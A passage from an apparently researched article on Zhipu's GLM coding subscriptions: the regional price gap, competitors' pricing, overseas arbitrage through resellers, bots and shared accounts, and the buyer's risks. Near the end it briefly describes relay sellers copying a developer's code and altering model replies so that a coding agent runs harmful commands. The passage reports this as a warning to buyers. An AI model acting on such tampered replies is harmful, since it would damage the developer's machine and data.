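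The third premise leaves out differences between the two markets that are unrelated to Zhipu's costs, such as competition. A developer abroad might compare Lite with Claude Pro at $20 a month, and Max with Anthropic's $200 plan. Zhipu's overseas prices were 10% and 20% lower, respectively. Mainland developers could choose cheaper entry-level plans from Alibaba, JD Cloud and ByteDance's cloud service, Volcano Engine, for about 40 yuan. American models were also harder for them to use. *OpenCode Coding Plan*, a Chinese tutorial from runoob, describes foreign models as inconvenient to reach and expensive.

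Incomes also differ. Economic output per person in the United States is about six times China's, so American developers can usually afford to pay more. But Zhipu had only two price lists, one for mainland China and one for everywhere else, so its overseas price didn't vary with local incomes. In India, where output per person is about a fifth of China's, developers had to pay $18 for a plan that cost Chinese developers $7.17.

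Competition and income are common reasons for price discrimination. They explain why location could affect the price without affecting the cost, so they do not refute the complaint. Calling this unfair also assumes that everyone should pay the same for the same product. Many people accept student discounts, and the mainland fee could be seen the same way, as a discount for a poorer market.

The price history makes that description less convincing. Both groups started at about $3 in 2025. In April, Zhipu raised the overseas fee, in effect adding a surcharge for overseas subscribers, rather than lowering the mainland fee to help developers with less money.

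Zhipu has given reasons for individual price increases, but they do not explain the gap. The user growth it cited in February strained the service in both markets, and neither BigModel's July notice nor the *Plan Update Announcement* explains why overseas subscribers had been paying more. It is therefore an inference that Zhipu based its overseas fees on American competitors' prices, although the fees fit it well.

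### Other companies' regional prices

remio calls Zhipu's dual pricing unusual among major AI companies and contrasts it with the uniform API prices of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison mixes two kinds of product. Zhipu's own API prices are also nearly the same in both markets, and the gap at issue is in its subscriptions.

Other Chinese companies have similar price gaps in their coding subscriptions. The table gives monthly fees for Alibaba Cloud's plan in March 2026 and for the plans that the Shanghai AI company MiniMax and the electronics maker Xiaomi sold in November.

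| Company | Overseas fees | Mainland fees (yuan) | Overseas fee as a multiple of the mainland fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, April to July | $18, $72, $160 | 49, 149, 469 | 2.5, 3.3, 2.3 |
| MiniMax | $22, $55, $132 | 49, 119, 469 | 3.1, 3.2, 1.9 |
| Alibaba | $10, $50 | 40, 200 | 1.7, 1.7 |
| Xiaomi | $6, $16, $50, $100 | 39, 99, 329, 659 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 |

Alibaba charged overseas customers 71% more than mainland customers for each of its two plans, though it recommended the same four models in both markets, including GLM-5. New mainland customers could get their first month for 7.9 or 39.9 yuan, according to runoob. The mainland Lite plan's price is a useful comparison for Zhipu's earlier pricing, but Alibaba had stopped selling that plan to new customers by April.

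MiniMax's gap is about as large as Zhipu's was. The gap appears smaller for its most expensive plan, Build, than for the other two, but overseas Build subscribers may also get less usage. According to jia.je, MiniMax's Chinese documentation gives Build 12 times the usage of the cheapest plan, while the international documentation gives it 7.5 times. If both are correct and the cheapest plan includes the same usage everywhere, overseas Build subscribers pay 3.1 times as much per unit of usage as mainland subscribers, in line with the other plans.

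MiniMax changed its prices much as Zhipu did. On 26 August it raised its overseas subscription fees by 10%, from $20, $50 and $120 to their present levels, and left its Chinese subscription fees unchanged. As with Zhipu, the difference between markets is in the subscription fees. MiniMax's per-token prices are almost the same in both markets. Input to its M3.1-Flash model costs $0.15 per million tokens abroad and 1 yuan, or just under 15 cents, in China.

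One reason may be that API customers can easily compare prices and move their requests to another host. Subscriptions are harder to compare because each combines a quota, a set of tools and a model. That would give a company more freedom to set subscription prices by what customers in each market will pay.

Xiaomi charges overseas subscribers at most 10% more than mainland ones, which suggests that a Chinese company does not have to charge much more abroad. The difference could be due to payment fees or rounding. Dual pricing was common among Chinese coding plans in 2026 but not universal, and Zhipu's gap was at the upper end of the range.

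American companies also vary subscription prices by country. OpenAI introduced its low-cost ChatGPT Go plan in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and charged $8 when it brought the plan to the United States in January 2026. The ratio between the two prices is smaller than Zhipu's, and OpenAI charges more in its home market, so American customers pay the higher price in both cases. remio's comparison covers only Anthropic's API, so it does not show whether Claude subscriptions cost the same everywhere.

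Zhipu's overseas Lite fee rose unusually fast, from the $3 offer to $18 within ten weeks. Customers may not much mind a regional price difference that is already there when they first visit a website, but many of Zhipu's overseas customers had seen the lower price first.

### How the gap closed for new buyers

When the credits-based plan replaced V2 on 30 July, the fees for new mainland buyers rose to 118, 538 and 1,078 yuan.

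| Plan | Old mainland fee | New mainland fee | Increase | Overseas fee | Overseas as a multiple of new mainland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 49 yuan | 118 yuan ($17.28) | 141% | $18 | 1.04 |
| Pro | 149 yuan | 538 yuan ($78.77) | 261% | $72 | 0.91 |
| Max | 469 yuan | 1,078 yuan ($157.83) | 130% | $160 | 1.01 |

Each mainland fee rose to roughly match the overseas fee for the same plan. This suggests that Zhipu based the new prices on its overseas price list, although it has not said so. The mainland Pro plan now costs about $7 a month more than the overseas one.

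The overseas Lite fee still starts at $18, and Pro and Max probably still cost $72 and $160. The Pro and Max fees come from HyScaler's July listing, which describes the older plan with its pool of prompts. TokenPlans' *Changelog* (2026), which has tracked coding subscriptions since 2 August, recorded five changes for Z.ai by 20 September and classed none as worse for customers, so an increase in August or early September is unlikely.

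Discounts had little effect on the new price gap. 吕 reports that until 15 August, mainland buyers got 20% off a quarterly plan and 30% off an annual one. Overseas buyers had the same discounts in July. With the annual discount, Lite cost 82.6 yuan ($12.09) a month on the mainland and $12.60 abroad.

On 2 September, Zhipu opened a store on Tmall, Alibaba's shopping site for established brands. According to 金融界, the store charges the same new mainland fees as Zhipu's website for all three individual plans. *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (Ma, 2026) confirms that Pro had risen from 149 to 538 yuan. The store also sells team plans at 598 yuan a seat with a two-seat minimum, so the smallest team pays 1,196 yuan a month.

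Zhipu's willingness to raise its mainland fee from 49 yuan to 118 casts some doubt on the idea that local competition had kept the fee low. Volcano Engine still sells a 40-yuan plan that now includes GLM-5.3, although the model uses up the plan's quota quickly. If cheap rivals had been the main reason for Zhipu's old fee, more than doubling it should have been very risky. Zhipu may have decided that its mainland customers valued the plan more than it had assumed, or that it would rather lose some of them than serve so many at the old price.

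Another possible motive is that the large price gap encouraged overseas developers to buy the mainland plan. In the earlier example, a single high price becomes the better choice once enough overseas customers switch to the cheaper plan. Zhipu has not published how many switched, so the example shows only that this motive would make sense.

### Who kept the old mainland price

Existing V2 subscribers kept the old mainland fees after 30 July. A Lite subscriber who joined in March can still upgrade to Pro for 149 yuan a month, while a new customer pays 538 yuan. According to BigModel, team subscribers can also renew on their old terms.

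Zhipu expected to have a purchase page ready by mid-August for mainland V1 subscribers who could still move to V2 at its old price. With yearly billing, they would pay 39.2 yuan ($5.74) a month for Lite. New customers and lapsed subscribers had to pay the new fees.

Overseas V2 subscribers could also keep and renew their plans, but they were already paying more than mainland subscribers. The price gap therefore remains among existing customers. A V2 Lite subscriber pays $7.17 a month on the mainland and $18 abroad before discounts. The gap will shrink only as mainland subscribers leave or switch to the new plan.

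They have little reason to do either. When Zhipu added GLM-5.4 to the plan in November, it gave V2 customers and customers on the credits-based plan the same 50% increase in their quota for that model, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

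## How overseas developers bought mainland plans

In April 2026, a developer abroad who subscribed to the mainland Max plan instead of the overseas one saved $91 a month for the same quota. Economists call this arbitrage, which means buying a product where it is cheap to use or resell it where it is expensive. Foreign developers discussed how to do it, and resellers offered to help them, but nobody has published how many succeeded.

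### Direct purchases, resellers and shared accounts

The most direct way to buy a mainland plan was to open an account on BigModel and pay in yuan. The buyer needed a payment method that BigModel accepted and had to get one of the plans released each day. The account then belonged to the person who used it.

A developer who could not pay in yuan could ask someone in China to buy the plan. If the reseller only paid for a plan on the buyer's own account, their dealings mostly ended once the plan was active. A buyer who took over a ready-made account depended on the seller for as long as the subscription lasted, because whoever controls the phone number linked to an account can usually recover the account.

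Several people could also share one account. This saves money even without a price gap between countries, because the larger plans give more use per dollar. Five people splitting the mainland Max plan would each have paid $13.73 a month for four times the quota of the $18 overseas Lite plan. Five people splitting the overseas Max plan would each have paid $32 for 80% of the overseas Pro quota, at less than half the Pro price. People sharing an account might have interfered with one another's use, though, because Zhipu limits how many requests an account can make at once.

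### How many people bought one

In April, the Chinese AI news outlet Machine Heart reported that developers abroad were asking whether they needed a Chinese identity document, had to link the Chinese payment app Alipay, or could use a foreign credit card. It also reported that other people were offering to buy plans for them, much as ticket scalpers do. The questions show interest, but they also suggest that many of the people asking had not bought a plan yet. The article's English summary doesn't give the number of buyers or the resellers' fees.

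remio goes a little further and states that developers with access to Chinese payment systems did buy the mainland plan and use it abroad. It names no buyers and gives no source for this. Neither account mentions foreigners sharing mainland accounts.

Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, is an obvious place to look for resellers because individuals also sell digital subscriptions there. No Xianyu listing for a mainland GLM plan with both a date and a price has been found. Such a listing would show the seller's asking price, but not whether anyone paid it.

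Machine Heart's headline describes the demand as a "rush", and remio's describes the plan as having "went viral in North America". The second phrase mainly refers to the $3 introductory offer, which Zhipu itself sold to overseas customers, so people who signed up for it were not engaged in arbitrage. But they formed a large group of developers who had seen a much lower price and had a reason to look for one again.

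Zhipu's 2025 total of more than 242,000 paying developers can't be used to measure the trade because it does not separate foreign users of the mainland plan from everyone else. It also predates the April increase, which created most of the price gap. Only Zhipu has the records needed for a better estimate, and even those would be hard to interpret, because a Chinese developer who routes traffic through another country would look like a foreign buyer and a foreigner living in Shanghai would look like a domestic one.

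The opposite trade is better documented. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026) reports that developers in mainland China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, get access through account sellers and relay services. Anthropic's prospectus attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers the company later found to have broken its rules, but that share covers every kind of violation in every country.

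"Rush" is therefore a reasonable description of the online interest, but there is no evidence of a rush of purchases. The trade was probably small compared with ordinary overseas subscriptions, since foreign buyers had to use a Chinese website and payment system to get a plan that kept selling out. On Z.ai, they could pay with a bank card or PayPal.

### Anthropic's restrictions in April

Part of the interest in GLM came from developers who were unhappy with Claude. Late on Friday, 3 April, Anthropic's Boris Cherny announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The change took effect the next day. Subscribers could still use Claude in those tools, but they had to pay by the token, through either the API or a new "extra usage" system.

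Anthropic did not raise the subscription fee, and people who used Claude only in Anthropic's own tools paid the same as before. But The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of other users faced cost increases of up to 50 times what they had paid each month. At that maximum, someone on the $20 plan would pay $1,000 a month, which is plausible only for a developer whose agents run for much of the day. To soften the change, Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit equal to a month's fee, according to an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*.

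Axios attributes the decision to the cost of power users who want agents running constantly. Zhipu needs quotas for the same reason, but it still included OpenClaw in its flat fee. GLM-5.1's weights came out on 7 April, three days after the Claude change. OpenClaw users were therefore looking for a cheaper model just as Zhipu was promoting one.

Anthropic later restored a small allowance. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude, told users that from 15 June each Claude subscription would include a separate monthly credit for outside tools. The credit would be $20 on Pro and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. At API prices, $20 pays for about two and a half of the example sessions on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the earlier estimate, Zhipu's $18 Lite plan covered about 57 such sessions on GLM-5.1 outside peak hours.

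The other complaint was about identity checks. Anthropic said it was introducing them "for a few use cases", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Users might be asked to verify their identity when they opened certain features or during routine platform checks, so many subscribers may never have been asked. Machine Heart, however, presents the checks as mandatory for Claude users.

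Those who did needed a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card at hand, and Anthropic might also ask for a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, scans and digital IDs. A later version, *Identity verification*, states that the verification company Persona holds the ID and selfie outside Anthropic's own systems. The rules were in place by 13 April, the date of the older text in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, and the list of what users need was the same in June.

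Zhipu roughly doubled the price of its overseas GLM plan on 11 or 12 April, depending on the time zone. Within the same ten-day period, Claude became more expensive for some developers and more intrusive for others. Because these changes came so close together, it is hard to tell which of them motivated any particular buyer.

Anthropic's restrictions gave developers a reason to leave Claude, but those who left could subscribe on Z.ai. Only the price gap gave them a reason to choose BigModel instead. The mainland plan was also a strange choice for anyone who objected to identity checks, because Chinese rules in force since 2023 require companies that offer AI-generated content to verify users' real identities, for example by phone number or identity document.

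### Scalpers and purchase bots in China

Foreign buyers were competing for plans that mainland developers already found frustrating to buy. Machine Heart describes the 10:00 release as a flash sale that overloaded the purchase page and supported a growing number of resellers. *智谱 GLM Coding 抢购机器人实战*, written by a developer in March, says that Pro often sold out within minutes.

In April, the 10:00 sale in Beijing began at 10 p.m. the previous evening in New York and at 4 a.m. in Berlin. A German developer who did not want to get up for it had a reason to pay a reseller, even if BigModel would have accepted the payment.

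Some people automated the purchase. OSS Insight's *OLmatter/glm-coding-helper* describes a free browser script that tries to buy a plan with one click. It can run in several windows at once and retry when the site rejects it. It also solves puzzles in which buyers must click on particular Chinese characters. This indicates that the purchase process included a check against bots, which would also have stopped foreigners who can't read Chinese.

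The script had 35 forks (copies made by other GitHub users), which suggests that interest in purchase bots went beyond one or two programmers. The number of bots in use could be higher or lower than 35, because people often fork a project without running it, and others can run the original without forking it. There is also no sign of whether the script's users were buying for themselves or for resale.

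Scarcity and the price gap gave resellers two groups of customers. Mainland developers might pay extra to avoid another morning of failed attempts to buy a plan. Foreign developers would pay up to the overseas price, which was about 1,092 yuan a month for Max. A reseller who got the Max plan for 469 yuan could add as much as 623 yuan before Z.ai became cheaper for a foreign buyer. Because Zhipu limited the number of new plans, each one that went abroad left one fewer for mainland developers.

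Most of the scalping may have been unrelated to overseas demand. Zhipu introduced the daily limit in January, when mainland and overseas prices were still close, and a shortage alone is enough to attract scalpers. Reports of busy resellers in China are therefore poor evidence of a large cross-border trade.

Both sources of profit shrank at the end of July, when Zhipu closed the price gap for new buyers and, as 吕 reported, reopened subscriptions. Older mainland accounts remained valuable because they still renew at the old price. Anyone who took over an old Max account would still save about $91 a month, but Zhipu forbids such transfers on its overseas platform.

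### Zhipu's rules and how it enforces them

Zhipu licenses each overseas subscription to one person. Subscribers may not resell it, pass other people's requests through it, or share, rent, lend or transfer it, even for free or to a colleague. They may also use it only in supported tools. remio mentions copilot-proxy, a program that makes GLM available in tools that do not normally accept it. A subscriber who uses it, even one who paid full price, may be breaking the rules.

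The penalties start with slower service or a frozen account, and Zhipu may ban an account after more than three violations. Subscribers can appeal. Zhipu also reserves the right to suspend or end a subscription sooner, without a refund, if it reasonably suspects sharing or resale.

These rules clearly prohibit sharing an account or selling a ready-made one. They are less clear about a reseller who only pays for someone else's account, since the subscriber is also the user. Buying directly involves neither sharing nor resale. Z.ai's subscription rules also do not restrict where subscribers live, although they do require accurate billing details.

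BigModel's own terms apply to mainland plans. They probably prohibit resale, as Z.ai's do. It is less clear whether they restrict where customers live. Z.ai's terms don't mention residence, but Zhipu has a commercial reason to keep overseas customers off the cheaper platform and no such reason to keep mainland customers off the more expensive one.

There are no known reports of Zhipu closing a mainland account because its user was abroad. Zhipu may have tolerated the practice, had more urgent problems, or not looked for it. Users who lost accounts this way may also have preferred not to complain in public.

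Zhipu could probably find many of these users. Claude Code had contained a hidden check since April that used time zones and web domains to identify users in China, according to a news item in DoNews' *Claude*. Anthropic called the check an experiment against abuse and said it would remove it in early July. A company that runs a model also sees the network address of every request, so it could easily notice a mainland account that is active only from Chicago.

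### The buyer's savings and risks

The saving of $91.33 a month on Max is the most a buyer could expect with monthly billing. A reseller's fee reduces it, and so does the chance of losing the account. Suppose that a buyer loses access at the very start of a month, gets no refund and then pays $160 for the overseas plan. If p is the chance of this happening in any month, the expected monthly cost is:

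$68.67 + reseller's fee + p × $160

The mainland plan is cheaper if this comes to less than $160. The fees in the table are assumptions, because resellers' real fees are unknown.

| Reseller's monthly fee | Saving if nothing goes wrong | Risk of loss at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $91.33 | 57% |
| $20 | $71.33 | 45% |
| $40 | $51.33 | 32% |
| $60 | $31.33 | 20% |

On these numbers, buying a mainland plan looks attractive. Even with a $40 fee, the buyer would have to lose the account nearly one month in three before the overseas plan became the better deal. The mainland plan would compare even better if a lost account had worked for part of the month.

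The table leaves out the cost of the interruption, which may be larger than the subscription for a working programmer. If losing access in the middle of a project costs $300 worth of time, the break-even risk with a $20 fee falls from 45% to 16%. Paying by the year lowers the mainland fee by 20%, or about $165 over the year, but the buyer risks $659 upfront instead of $69.

Lite buyers save only $10.83 a month before the reseller's fee, and a reseller has to do about as much work to buy a Lite plan as a Max plan. A $10 fee would leave the buyer with 83 cents. Reselling therefore made sense mainly for Max and, to a lesser extent, Pro.

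Buying through a reseller carries risks that buying directly does not. The reseller may take the money and deliver nothing, or sell the same account to several people, who then use up each other's quota. The buyer would also have to rely on the reseller to pass on any refund, because refunds normally go to whoever made the payment. Zhipu has a no-refund rule but sometimes makes exceptions. In February, according to DoNews, it offered refunds when it apologized for unclear rules and a clumsy upgrade process.

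The most serious danger comes from sellers who don't provide an account but forward the developer's requests to the model through their own server. A coding agent sends large parts of a project with every request, so the seller can copy the source code and any passwords in it. The seller can also change the model's replies, which could cause the agent to run harmful commands on the developer's computer.

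李 (2026), in *250元的AI工具积分只卖8.8元？*, warned in September that sellers of cheap AI credits might intercept buyers' code and resell it. The article's title cites 250 yuan of credits sold for 8.8 yuan, a 96% discount. The article is not specifically about GLM, but a price that low is a warning sign. The mainland Max plan cost 57% less than the overseas one, so a reseller who bought plans honestly could not have offered close to 96% off. A seller charging that little must be getting access, or making money from buyers, in some other way.
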